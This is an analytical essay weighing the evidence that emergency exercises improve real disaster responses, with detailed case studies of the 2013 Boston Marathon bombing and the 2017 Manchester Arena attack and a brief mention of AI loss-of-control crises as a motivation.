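# Do Repeated Exercises Improve Real Emergency Responses? The Evidence, and What It Means for AI Crises

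## What would show that an exercise improved a real response?

An emergency exercise is a planned rehearsal of the response to an invented emergency. Hospitals, airports, fire services and governments hold exercises to prepare for events that few of their staff have faced, such as a bombing, a plane crash or a pandemic, and regulators often require them to. Most people who run exercises believe they work. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, for example, responders gave earlier drills much of the credit for how well the city coped. That belief may well be right, but it is hard to check. Whether exercises work also matters for emergencies with very little history, such as a loss of control over AI, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily regain control.

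### Types of exercise, and how often organisations hold them

Practitioners sort exercises into discussion-based ones, where people talk, and operations-based ones, where people act. In a tabletop exercise, the best-known discussion-based type, a facilitator describes an emergency and the participants say what they would do. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the facilitator may leave the scenario fixed or keep changing it with new messages, such as a simulated phone call. Exercise Julius, a mass-casualty tabletop from April 2024, is a typical example listed in *EPRR Exercise Dates* from Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust, an English hospital group.

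Operations-based exercises vary in scale. In a drill, one organisation practises one operation, such as clearing its emergency department. In a command-post exercise, which FEMA calls a functional exercise, managers open their coordination centre and direct a response in real time, usually without moving ambulances or patients. For example, a hospital's on-call executives might spend a morning responding to invented reports of a flood. A full-scale exercise deploys people and vehicles from several agencies at once. Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport's *2026 Full-Scale Triennial Exercise* (2026) describes one planned for 28 October 2026, in which more than two dozen partner agencies and over 270 volunteers will take part in a simulated aircraft accident lasting about four hours.

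The Phoenix exercise exists because federal rules require airports of its class to hold a full-scale exercise at least every 36 months (eCFR, *Airport emergency plan*). In England, NHS England's *NHS Emergency Preparedness Resilience and Response Framework* (2022) requires every organisation funded by the National Health Service to test its communications at least every six months, hold a tabletop exercise at least every year, and hold both a command-post exercise and a live exercise, such as one with simulated casualties arriving at an emergency department, at least every three years. Organisations assess their own compliance, according to NHS England's *2026/27 Emergency preparedness, resilience and response (EPRR) annual assurance process* (2026). In the United States, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid introduced a tighter timetable for healthcare facilities. ShakeOut's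 *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About CMS Emergency Preparedness Regulation* (about 2017) describes two tests a year, one of them a full-scale community exercise if the facility has access to one.

Both health systems let a real emergency replace some exercises. NHS England accepts one in place of a live exercise if the organisation logs the lessons and draws up an action plan. After a real emergency, the American rule exempted a facility from its full-scale exercise for a year. This policy is sensible, but it makes research harder because the hospital with the most real experience may have the fewest recorded exercises.

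### Kirkpatrick's four levels

Researchers who evaluate exercises often use Donald Kirkpatrick's scheme for workplace training, which sorts evidence of a training effect into four levels: reactions, learning, behaviour and results. Suppose that in March, staff at an invented hospital, Marsh Lane General, rehearse the arrival of 40 casualties from a coach crash. In November, a real train derailment sends them 35.

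Reactions are what participants think of the exercise. At Marsh Lane, 90 per cent of them tick a box to say that they feel better prepared. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes a tabletop after which more than 85 per cent of participants in Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. Such evidence is easy to collect but weak, because participants could give the same score to any enjoyable day with a good facilitator, however little they learned.

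Learning is what participants know or can do afterwards. Marsh Lane's nurses take a quiz on the major incident plan before and after the exercise, and the average mark rises from 50 to 80. Some researchers add an intermediate level called applied learning. *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness* reserves that label for realistic decisions that somebody scores against an external standard during the exercise. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* provides good evidence of this kind. Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two full-scale exercises at least four months apart. Assessors found that the share of expected actions completed rose from 69 to 84 per cent, and the time taken to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. Those are large gains, but all four pharmacies did both exercises,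 so nobody knows how a pharmacy that had skipped the first would have done in the second, or in a real disaster.

Behaviour is what people do during the real event. On the night of the derailment, Marsh Lane's charge nurse empties the emergency department using the routine from the March exercise, and the timed log records this. Results are what that behaviour changes for the patients, such as fewer of the 35 dying, or the worst injured reaching an operating theatre sooner, than would have happened without the exercise. Results are hard to establish because the November derailment happened only once, so nobody can observe how the same patients would have fared without the exercise.

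Few studies measure the top levels of this scale. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, reviewed 13 studies of tabletops about the care of casualties before they reach hospital. Ten studies measured reactions, ten learning and eight applied learning, but only two measured behaviour and three measured results. Three is a generous count, because in one of those studies "results" meant scores for hospital preparedness over two years, and in another it meant organisational changes such as a new simulation platform and further courses. Only the third, on the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, involved a real mass-casualty response. A 2017 review reached a similar conclusion. According to a summary in *Exercise Program* (2026) by ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service,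 the review found that exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence, but that it is unclear whether those gains help in an actual emergency.

### Why so few studies reach results

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020), the Manchester study, attributes the gap mainly to the rarity and unpredictability of mass-casualty incidents. To illustrate the effect of rarity with invented figures, suppose that exercises cut deaths among critically injured patients from 12 in 100 to 9 in 100, which would be an excellent result. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 1,640 critically injured patients from hospitals that had exercised and the same number from hospitals that had not. If each incident brings a hospital 20 such patients, each group would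 need 82 incidents. The true requirement is higher, because the calculation treats patients as independent cases, while patients in one disaster share the same staff, weather and cause of injury.

Nobody assigns exercises at random and then waits for a disaster, either. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) reviews 17 studies, all of them observational, whose numbers could not be pooled. A health ministry could draw lots for which hospitals get an extra exercise, but it would then have to wait a very long time for enough disasters to compare the hospitals. The one randomised trial in the review by Prashanth and colleagues used 83 Thai paramedic students, and its follow-up test came a week later.

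Comparing a hospital with its own past does not solve the problem either, because disasters differ too much for one to serve as the benchmark for another. Marsh Lane might have handled a factory fire badly five years earlier, but burns and crush injuries have different death rates, and the hospital may have gained a trauma unit since then.

### What can go wrong with the evidence that exists

Without trials, researchers rely on case studies, surveys, and comparisons between organisations that did and did not exercise. The usual worry about these comparisons is confounders, which are factors that go with exercising and could themselves explain a better response, such as money or good management. A hospital that can release a hundred staff for a day probably also has more surgeons and a larger blood supply. Size may also be a confounder. *Hospital disaster planning in south-western Germany*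 surveyed 214 clinics and found that a quarter held no emergency exercises. Clinics with fewer than 300 beds made up the largest part of that quarter, though this may partly reflect how many small clinics there are. If the clinics without exercises did worse in a disaster, either lack of practice or lack of beds could explain it.

Surveys and interviews rely on self-report. I would not discard such accounts, but people who have given up days to an exercise have reasons to think the time was well spent, and people who organise exercises have more. Skryabina and colleagues relied on responders' own accounts of Manchester. They disclose that three of the five authors worked for the emergency response department of Public Health England when the exercises took place, though none belonged to the delivery teams.

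 A nurse can say reliably whether she recognised the plan on the night. She cannot say whether her patients would have died without it.

Hindsight distorts the same accounts. Almost all studies of real disasters look back after the event, as *Risk Mitigation Measures Captured by a Tertiary Hospital's Disaster Simulation* points out, so they can miss the fine detail of how clinicians adapted. Knowing how the response turned out can also change how interviewees describe a half-remembered exercise. They can credit it with teaching them what to do if the response went well, or dismiss it as box-ticking if the response went badly. Radio logs and timestamps recorded during the response are much less open to this distortion.

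Luck can also matter more than anything else in a single event. A hospital has two shifts of staff in the building if a train derails at shift change, but only a skeleton crew if it derails at four in the morning. The casualties may be five minutes from three trauma centres or an hour from the nearest one. A researcher with only one case can list these factors but can't separate their effects from those of the exercise.

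The choice of cases biases the evidence before anyone analyses it. People write up a good response that followed drills as a success for drills, but after a bad one the inquiry tends to report a failure of communications, command or radios and mention the drills only briefly near the end. Responses by people who had never rehearsed, whether good or bad, get even less attention. A fair tally would include good and bad responses, both with and without earlier drills. Research on exercises also tends to cover single cases. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, 10 of the 15 articles described and evaluated one exercise each.

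### Three ways an exercise could help

Even proof that exercises help would not show how they help. There are at least three possible explanations, and they imply different results, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Rehearsal makes people familiar with their role, the procedure and what the event will feel like. If this familiarity is what improves real responses, the benefit should be mostly limited to the people who attended. It should fade over months as they forget, and shrink whenever one of them resigns. It should be greatest when the real event resembles the rehearsed one.

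Rehearsing together builds relationships between people in different teams or organisations. They learn whom to call, what those people can do and whether to trust them. Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier studies that found discussion and networking to be the most valuable part of a tabletop exercise. Because these relationships are between particular people, an exercise inside one hospital should do little for its dealings with the fire service. The relationships should last longer than memory of a procedure, especially if the people meet at work between exercises, and the topic of the scenario should matter less. The main weakness is staff turnover, because a person who leaves takes all their relationships with them.

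A tested plan is one that people have tried out in an exercise, along with its equipment and staffing, and then corrected. It should benefit everyone who works under it, including the nurse who joined last week. The benefit depends little on memory and survives staff turnover as long as newcomers learn where to find the plan, but the plan will go out of date as wards move and phone numbers change. Official guidance tends to favour this mechanism. NHS England writes that "Roles within the plan, not individuals, are exercised", though it adds that individuals also gain skill and confidence. The model report in the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Good Practice Annexes* likewise states that the exercise did not assess anyone's competence.

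The three are hard to tell apart in practice. At Marsh Lane, a researcher could compare staff who attended in March with staff who did not. If only the attenders did well in November, that would point to familiarity. If both groups did equally well, the corrected plan may have helped everyone, the attenders may have guided their colleagues, or the exercise may have made no difference, and the researcher could not tell which. The results from the Swiss pharmacies are hard to interpret for a similar reason. After the first exercise, three of them wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing plan, so by the second exercise the staff had both more practice and better plans.

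### How often, how recently, how realistically, and with what follow-up

The frequency and recency of exercises are different quantities, though people often talk about them as one. Frequency is how many exercises an organisation holds in a given period, and recency is how little time has passed between its last exercise and the real event. If exercises come at regular intervals and disaster strikes at random, the average time since the last exercise is half the interval, which is six months for a yearly tabletop and eighteen months for a live exercise held every three years. A study that compares organisations that exercise often with those that exercise rarely is therefore also comparing recent practice with older practice.

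How often a hospital exercises depends on what one counts. East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust (2024) reported a communications exercise in March 2024 but no tabletop exercise since 2019, and cited its real responses to COVID-19 and strikes as a source of learning. HTN's *NHS England outlines themes for emergency preparedness, resilience and response programme* (2024) describes a national programme of seven themes, including cyber incidents, adverse weather and mass casualties. NHS organisations work through the themes one a year from October 2024. A hospital that kept strictly to the programme would exercise every year but rehearse mass casualties only once every seven years.

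Realism is how closely an exercise reproduces the conditions of the event. A tabletop exercise in a meeting room is the least realistic kind, and an unannounced live exercise with the night staff is close to the most realistic. Realism matters because, as Skryabina and colleagues note, operations-based exercises have exposed errors that discussion and normal practice had missed. It also costs more, so organisations tend to choose between realistic exercises and frequent ones. Fewer than a third of the German clinics that held exercises ran full ones.

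Follow-up is what the organisation does with the findings. NHS England requires a log of what worked, what needs changing and what has changed as a result, and FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) tells organisations to track each corrective action until they have resolved it. Familiarity should depend mostly on recency and realism, while tested plans should depend mostly on follow-up. Relationships should depend on who took part, which none of the four properties captures. A hospital that exercises every three years and fixes every fault it finds could easily have a better plan than one that exercises monthly but doesn't act on the findings. A study that only counted exercises would still rank the second hospital higher.

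## Did drills save lives after the Boston Marathon bombing?

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. Three people died at the scene, and every injured person who reached a hospital alive survived. Drills may deserve some of the credit that responders gave them, but Boston was also lucky in several ways, and some of its most useful preparation had little to do with drills.

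### From the finish line to the operating theatre

The first bomb exploded at 2:49 pm and the second 13 seconds later, about 180 yards away, according to Massachusetts' official review, the *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014). Spectators, runners, police officers and firefighters started treating the injured at once, often by tying tourniquets (tight bands that stop the bleeding from a limb). Medical volunteers ran over from the Alpha Medical Tent, set up just past the finish line for exhausted runners. Their colleagues in the tent moved the runners aside to make room. One volunteer kept telling people over the loudspeakers to leave the centre aisle clear, so the worst injured could go straight through to the ambulances at the back.

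Sixteen ambulances were already waiting nearby. At 2:55 Boston EMS, the city's ambulance service, radioed for more, and nine private companies committed another 73. The first ambulance with a critically wounded patient left at 2:58, and the last critical patient left at 3:37, 48 minutes after the first blast. *Why Was Boston Strong?* (Leonard, Cole and colleagues, 2014), a Harvard study based on interviews with senior commanders, gives a figure of 22 minutes for clearing everybody with serious injuries. The state's figure of 48 minutes is probably more reliable because it comes from a detailed timeline, although many of the times in it are approximate.

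Boston EMS posted loading officers at both blast sites and behind the tent. They worked with a dispatch centre that assigns patients to hospitals according to their injuries and each hospital's spare capacity. Brigham and Women's Hospital ("the Brigham") took 20 per cent of the ambulance patients, the largest share. The city's five adult Level I trauma centres (the highest American grade) together took 73 per cent, and no hospital had more patients than it could handle.

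At Massachusetts General Hospital, six patients were in surgery within 30 minutes of arriving, according to *‘Organized chaos'*, a HealthExec article about a 2018 talk by one of the hospital's administrators. Emergency departments told Leonard and colleagues that they had treated each patient on arrival, and that almost nobody had to wait for a team to finish with another patient.

### How many people were hurt

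The state counted three dead and 264 injured, 16 of whom lost limbs in the explosions. The death toll excludes Sean Collier, a police officer the bombers shot dead three days later. Early injury totals were lower, partly because some people went home or back to their hotels and sought treatment hours or days later. For example, Relias Media's *The Boston Marathon bombings* put the injured at nearly 200. Ambulances carried only 118 people.

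Patient counts for individual hospitals vary too. For the Brigham, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts gives 23, slides from RIEMA, Rhode Island's emergency management agency, give 25, and CRICO's *Boston Marathon Reflection* gives 39. Of those 39, 23 arrived in the first 45 minutes, so the lower figures probably leave out later arrivals.

The number of critically injured patients matters more for judging the response, but the sources differ widely on it. Harvard School of Public Health's *Years of preparation helped Boston respond to marathon tragedy* gives 20. According to the state's review, ambulance crews put 60 patients in the most urgent category, though they had to decide quickly at the scene and presumably included some people who turned out to be less badly hurt. If there were 20 critical patients, their average risk of dying could have been as high as 14 in 100, because a group of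 that size with that risk would still all survive about one time in 20. With 60 patients, the limit is about 5 in 100. Zero deaths is a good result on either count, but if there were only 20 critical patients, luck could easily have contributed.

*Lessons from Boston* (2013), by Arthur Kellermann and Kobi Peleg in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives another common figure, a death rate of about 1 per cent (three deaths out of 267 casualties). This is a poor measure of hospital care, since all three died before reaching hospital and fewer than half of the survivors travelled by ambulance.

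### The preparation that people credit

Boston's agencies rehearsed together often. Planning for each marathon ended with a tabletop exercise, and in 2012 the scenarios included a grandstand collapse at the finish line with mass casualties. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, the initial response to the bombs was similar to what participants had practised for the collapse. The region also held Urban Shield, a 24-hour full-scale exercise, every year, and earlier editions had covered terrorist attacks with mass casualties. Hospitals took part in exercises with other agencies and ran their own drills.

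Massachusetts General had also rewritten its emergency plans on the advice of clinicians with experience of real attacks, and had put a lot of time into exercising the new plans. Paul Biddinger, who ran emergency preparedness there, recalled in AAMC's *When worst happens teaching hospitals are ready* that the advisers had called many parts of the old plans unrealistic. Real attacks had unfolded much faster than the planners assumed, and with much less clear information, so a hospital that waited until it was sure of the facts would respond badly. Because at least some of the corrections came from people who had been through attacks, an exercise alone might not have found the same faults.

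CDC's *Hospital Preparedness and the Boston Marathon Bombing* (2013) reports that the Brigham had conducted 78 "large scale emergency drills" in the previous eight years. In The Hospitalist, the Brigham's Dr Walls counted 73 disaster drills since 2006, some of them citywide. The two counts are compatible because they start from different dates and both work out to about ten drills a year.

The hospital's count of 78 may include some real activations of its emergency plan, such as for a blizzard. CDC says the Brigham "ran exercises and responded to real-life events" at every level from a single division to the whole state, but doesn't make clear whether the 78 includes both. If some of the events involved only one division, "large scale" overstates their size, and a typical nurse would have taken part in far fewer than 78. A hospital also may not need so many drills. Brigham Bulletin's *20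 Years After 9/11* (2021) quotes the newsletter's own report of a 1962 mock disaster at one of the hospitals that later became the Brigham. The report praised the staff's efficiency even though their last disaster drill had been three years earlier, but a hospital newsletter is likely to judge its own hospital favorably.

### Who says that the drills worked

The claim that drills saved lives assumes that fast sorting, transport and treatment kept patients alive, and that drills made the response fast. The first assumption is very plausible for people with severed limbs. The evidence for the second is almost entirely what participants said afterwards.

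In *Be Prepared*, another article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Biddinger, Baggish and Harrington (2013) argue that planning and training helped Boston's medical community respond. They cite the medical tents, the rapid call for extra resources and the hospitals' activation of their emergency plans. Harvard School of Public Health quotes their view that the response followed "a very carefully crafted and much-practiced set of plans". "We Fight Like We Train", co-written by Eric Goralnick, the Brigham's medical director of emergency preparedness, gives a similar account in the same journal. Biddinger and Goralnick knew the plans and the response as well as anybody, but they had also spent years building the programmes they credited.

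The state's review draws on more people. A contractor interviewed over 150, mostly in small groups, and read plans and other documents. Many agencies told the interviewers that Urban Shield had directly contributed to their readiness. However, the team in charge of the review came from agencies that had responded to the bombing, and a blogger at Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, complained that these agencies seemed to think they had done a very good job. The complaint is fair, although the reviewers also listed dozens of faults, some embarrassing. Boston Public Health Commission's *2013 Boston Marathon ESF-8 Health & Medical Operations* (2013) also attributes the patients' survival to years of coordinated planning. A review by DHS, FEMA's parent department, put more weight on relationships that agencies had formed before the attack.

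Leonard and colleagues, who worked at a university rather than for one of the responding agencies, make the most careful case. They conclude that preparation shaped the response "to a substantial degree", but by preparation they mean much more than exercises. They include planning for parades and sports finals, experience of winter storms, professional training, and a shared system of command. They also describe in detail how Boston was lucky. Their weakness is that they interviewed mainly senior commanders, who could describe how the agencies worked together but did not treat the wounded themselves.

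### Luck, geography and a public holiday

The bombs went off near tents with hundreds of medical staff but did not damage the tents. The bombs contained relatively weak explosive and rounded shrapnel, and most of the injuries were to the legs, where a tourniquet can stop the bleeding. A bomb that wounded the same number of people in the chest would probably have killed more of them, however often the hospitals had drilled. The explosions also happened outdoors, and no building collapsed.

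Location and timing also helped. Boston has eight Level I trauma centres within a few miles of the finish line, five for adults and three for children. The marathon falls on Patriots' Day, a state holiday, so the ambulances met little traffic. The patients also arrived around a change of shift. OR Manager's *Preparing for disaster* reports that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center had so many staff available that managers did not need to call anyone in. It adds that staff could find it much harder to reach the hospital after an earthquake or a tornado.

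Accounts differ on how much elective surgery hospitals had scheduled for the holiday. Leonard and colleagues write that they had none, while the Commonwealth of Massachusetts says only that they had less. According to HealthExec, the operating-room desk at Massachusetts General held back some elective cases after a staff member learned of the explosions from a friend's text rather than an official alert, so at least one hospital did have operations planned that day. The Brigham's own trainee doctors in the medical tent also warned it shortly before the official call at 2:54.

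Some Boston clinicians doubted that the disaster plans had mattered much on the day. Healthcare News recounts the view of Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer at the Brigham, that events moved too fast for the plans. The hospital's chief medical officer, Stanley Ashley, told Gawande, "I mostly let people do their jobs", and scores of staff came in without waiting for a call. Drills may be why people do their jobs calmly in a disaster, but trauma teams also treat shootings and car crashes every week, and this probably does more for a surgeon's skill than any exercise with volunteers acting as casualties.

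The medical tent makes it even harder to judge how much the drills helped, because the organisers' careful preparation came from a real emergency rather than a drill. The 2012 marathon took place in temperatures above 90°F, and runners with heat illness overwhelmed the medical tents and strained the hospitals. The organisers added capacity to treat people on the course in 2013 in case of another hot day.

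### What went wrong despite the drills

Patient identification went badly. Most of the first ambulance staff to arrive came on foot or by golf cart without triage tags, the labels that show how urgently a patient needs treatment and who they are. Several hospitals then had trouble sorting and tracking patients. In the worst mistake, somebody confused Krystle Campbell, who had died at the scene, with another woman, and her family heard that she was alive and would recover. Leonard and colleagues describe how a relative went into the hospital room hours later and found the other woman there.

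This failure counts against the view that exercises fix the problems they cover. Urban Shield's stated goals included assessing whether healthcare providers and hospitals could use the region's emergency tracking system and testing mass-casualty triage by ambulance crews. Healthcare Facilities Today reports that Goralnick later told Reuters the bombing was "worth more than 1,000 drills" because a real event exposes shortfalls like nothing else. After the bombing, Boston's hospitals designed a one-page disaster record for their patients.

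Tourniquets were also in short supply. Many police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff didn't carry tourniquet kits, so they used belts and shirts instead. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts found that this slowed them down, and recommended issuing a kit to every first responder. Hospitals ran low on surgical kits for amputations and damaged blood vessels, but neighbouring hospitals supplied them.

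Information did not always reach the people who needed it. By 3:00 pm commanders knew that the bombs had not released any chemical or radioactive material, but nobody told the hospitals. Clinicians there had to decide whether to decontaminate patients who were bleeding heavily. Having heard nothing, they correctly assumed there was no contamination. If they had assumed otherwise, they would have delayed surgery unnecessarily, and fewer patients might have survived. The agencies also had a shared radio channel for commanders, but some responders did not know the communications plan and went back to their usual channels.

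The manhunt later that week allows a rough comparison within the case. Leonard and colleagues found that senior commanders, who had practised forming a joint command many times, did it well both after the bombing and during the search for the bombers. Police officers from different forces, who met on the street in Watertown in the early hours of 19 April and again that evening, did much worse. They left their cars blocking the road, at least one group ignored an order from another agency's commander, and some officers fired with colleagues in the line of fire. Practice probably explains some of the difference, but Watertown began as a gunfight in the dark, with no command post set up beforehand, and the commanders also knew one another from running real events together.

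### Which actions needed drills?

The most useful test is to take each action that could have kept patients alive and ask what would have happened without drills.

Early control of bleeding probably saved more lives than anything else, and it depended least on drills. Many of the people who did it were bystanders who had never attended a Boston exercise. Others were doctors, nurses and recent veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. The wider use of tourniquets came from military medicine. Better drills might have revealed that the city's responders lacked tourniquets, but the existing drills evidently had not led anyone to issue them.

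It is less clear whether drills helped turn the tent into a casualty station. The volunteers, beds and ambulances would have been there for the race without any drills. Someone still had to recognise that the tent should become a collection point, move the runners and keep the aisle open, and the grandstand tabletop exercise may have helped the people in charge think of this quickly. Experienced emergency doctors might well have thought of it without the exercise, perhaps a few minutes later.

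The ambulance service's discipline looks more like the product of practice. Just after the explosions, a Boston EMS captain ordered crews to hold their positions until commanders knew where the blasts were and how large the incident was. Most people would instinctively drive straight to the injured, so training plausibly made the difference. The open roads are weaker evidence that drills had built reliable habits. Police dispatchers kept reminding officers over the radio not to block the ambulances, and officers did block the road when they rushed to Watertown four days later.

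Distributing patients among the hospitals was the action most likely to have depended on drills. Without direction, ambulance crews tend to go to a hospital that is close or familiar, so one emergency department could have filled up while others were half empty. Boston avoided this because it had an agreed procedure for any incident with more than ten patients, a dispatch centre to run it and people who knew how to use it. But the effect of exercises is hard to separate from that of real experience, because the city opens a coordination centre for distributing patients at every marathon, as well as on New Year's Eve and the Fourth of July. Boston also had several large trauma centres nearby, so it could have coped with a fairly uneven distribution.

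Hospitals had to clear space and bring surgeons and patients together. Most Boston hospitals had fully staffed their emergency operations centres by 2:57 p.m., eight minutes after the first bomb, but some had opened them that morning for the race. Drills probably helped staff to empty emergency departments and assign teams, because staff rehearse this in drills and few hospitals do it in an ordinary week. Without drills, staff would have tried to do the same, but more slowly and with more confusion.

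Drills were much less necessary for the surgery itself. One trauma centre director set up what Leonard and colleagues call "micro-sites", small areas where each team could concentrate on one patient as it would on any other day. If drills helped here, they helped the director more than the surgeons, because the director had to manage a disaster while the surgeons did familiar work.

Joint command, which the state and Harvard reviewers praise most, came too late to affect many of the injured. Commanders began finding one another on Boylston Street within moments, but the command centre at the Westin Hotel didn't open until 3:28, nine minutes before the last critical patient left the scene. Good relationships between agency heads mattered a lot for securing the city and finding the bombers, but much less for getting badly injured people to surgeons in time.

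There is moderately good evidence that drills made parts of the medical response faster and more orderly, especially the distribution of patients and the hospitals' preparations to receive them. Planning and practice of all kinds probably saved at least one life, though this is unproven. The evidence that drills alone did so is weak, because Boston had so many other advantages that the same patients might have survived a noticeably clumsier response. The outcomes in Boston also cannot show whether the Brigham's 78 drills were the right number, ten times too many or too few, because no patient died at any of the hospitals that took in the injured, so survival did not differ between them.

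## Why did Manchester's hospitals do well in 2017 while its emergency services failed?

At 10:31 pm on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber attacked the City Room, the foyer of the Manchester Arena, as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving a pop concert. The bomb killed 22 people. According to the second volume of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), a public inquiry chaired by Sir John Saunders, another 237 people were physically injured and 111 needed to go into hospital.

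Manchester offers a better comparison than Boston, where most of the medical response went well. Manchester's hospitals and emergency services dealt with the same bomb on the same night, and both had rehearsed terrorist attacks in the previous year or so. The hospitals coped well, but the police, fire and ambulance services failed to work together at the scene.

### Exercises Elsa and Socrates

In early 2017, Greater Manchester was still drafting a new plan for distributing casualties from a major incident among its hospitals. The plan set in advance how many patients of each type each hospital would take, so ambulance controllers could start sending patients without first calling hospitals to check for space. The risk was that the numbers were too high for the hospitals to manage.

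Skryabina and colleagues describe two exercises that tested the plan. Exercise Elsa, on 22 March, was a tabletop exercise for 108 health responders, mostly senior and middle-ranking commanders. Its scenario was two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties, including children and people with burns. Exercise Socrates, a week later, was operations-based and ran in real time. Its scenario was a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester Airport with 187 casualties. It used Emergo Train, a simulation kit in which magnetic figures on whiteboards represent patients. Ambulance staff used the draft plan to send these patients to hospitals, and hospital staff sorted them and planned their care as information came in.

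The real attack came 54 days after Socrates, and few hospitals will ever have an exercise that matches a disaster so closely. The exercise and the attack both involved a suicide bombing in Manchester with children among the wounded, and one responder whom Skryabina and colleagues interviewed remembered the numbers as very similar.

The ambulance service used the plan that night even though it was still a draft. One interviewee said nobody would have decided to use it without the confidence Socrates had given them. The Manchester Arena Inquiry accepted that the plan "worked well". Casualties went to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, and staff were waiting for them. The North West Ambulance Service has since finalised the plan.

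### What the survey found

Between August and December 2017, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to that year's attacks in Manchester and London. They received 86 responses, 79 of them about Manchester. Thirty-six respondents had attended an exercise, with 33 attending Elsa, Socrates or both, and three attending a London exercise. The other 50 had attended none of these. The table gives eight of the 18 comparisons between the two groups on the study's main measures.

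| What respondents rated | Exercised (36) | Not exercised (50) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Their team's training | 3.36 | 3.16 | 0.232 |
| Their own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.514 |
| Clarity of their own role (share saying yes) | 92% | 90% | 0.793 |
| Clarity of their team's role (share saying yes) | 89% | 92% | 0.493 |
| Their organisation's command, control and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.858 |
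| Their organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.489 |
| Their organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.411 |

The other ten comparisons, on training, equipment, resources and public queries, also showed no significant difference. Staff who had taken part in exercises gave a clearly higher rating on only one of the 18 measures, their own training.

If the exercises had no effect on any of the ratings, and the 18 tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 18, or about 0.0028. The training result, with a p-value of 0.001, is still below that.

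A second table in the study adds eight comparisons about major incident plans, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.05 / 26, or about 0.0019. The training result still passes, but more narrowly, because the published test statistic implies a p-value nearer 0.0015 than 0.001. One result from the second table also passes. In the exercised group, 89 per cent had practised their organisation's plan in the past three years, against 46 per cent of the others. This is unsurprising, since the exercises were themselves a chance to practise the plan. Exercised staff also more often said that the response had revealed limitations in the plan (86 against 64 per cent, p = 0.049) and that they understood how these would be addressed (89 against 62 per cent, p = 0.012), but neither result passes.

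So the difference in training ratings is probably not a fluke, but it is a modest finding, because people who have recently spent a day training for a bombing will naturally think better of their preparation for one. The ratings measure what Kirkpatrick calls reaction, which is how people felt about their training, and they are weak evidence of what anyone did on the night.

The lack of a difference in performance is also weaker evidence than it looks. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in personal performance of about 0.2 points worse to 0.5 points better for exercised staff. That range could easily include a useful improvement. Nearly everyone in both groups said that their role was clear, which left little room for exercises to help. Almost half of the "non-exercised" group had practised their plan in the previous three years,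 so the survey compares people who attended these particular exercises with people who did not.

As in the Marsh Lane example, people who missed the exercises may also have benefited from them, and the survey would not detect this. All the staff worked in hospitals that knew roughly how many patients to expect. One interviewee recalled colleagues saying they were glad he or she had been there, and Skryabina and colleagues warn about relying too much on experienced staff who had recently taken part in exercises.

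### What hospital staff credited

Of the 28 survey respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said the exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. The contrast is sharper among people who attended just one exercise: 19 out of 20 for Socrates and two out of five for Elsa. This fits the view that acting out a response teaches more than talking about it. But the Elsa group is tiny, and the two exercises were aimed at different people. Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most survey respondents had hands-on roles.

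Interviews with 21 Manchester responders, 13 of whom had taken part in an exercise, give a better idea of what changed. Much of what they described was familiarity. One responder panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found the card listing their tasks, "fell into training mode" and set up the control room "like clockwork". The exercise had been two months earlier, and the responder did not know whether the same thing would have happened after six.

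Others described relationships formed through the exercise, including within a single institution. One said that many staff in a huge hospital never see each other and have no idea what their colleagues do, and that Socrates had helped with that. Another recalled arriving on the night, recognising people from the exercise and getting straight to work.

The most persuasive examples are specific changes to how the hospitals worked. Staff in one emergency department moved patients through in one direction, which they had tried in the exercise, and they kept injured children with their injured parents. One clinician had learned from the exercise to leave operating-theatre space for head injuries, and said this had changed which patients went to theatre. The exercises had also exposed problems with supplying blood, and staff fixed some of these in the weeks before the attack. One staff member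 said the team could then concentrate on getting blood to patients instead of on "very basic, easy to fix niggles".

Skryabina and colleagues conclude that all this is "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. But the survey collected ratings from people who took part, and the interviews recorded what they remembered months later, so the evidence isn't objective. The researchers did not compare patients' death rates, or when departments cleared their beds or patients reached an operating theatre. Several interviewees said that the changes had saved lives, and they may have been right, but they had no way to check.

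Selection is also a problem, because employers passed on a link to the survey and staff decided whether to answer. People who had enjoyed Socrates may have been keener to reply. Five of the 21 interviewees were emergency planning staff, who have a professional interest in exercises, and none were junior doctors. Public Health England, which employed three of the authors, had helped to run the exercises and would have found a negative result awkward. To their credit, the authors published all the comparisons that showed no difference and listed most of these limitations.

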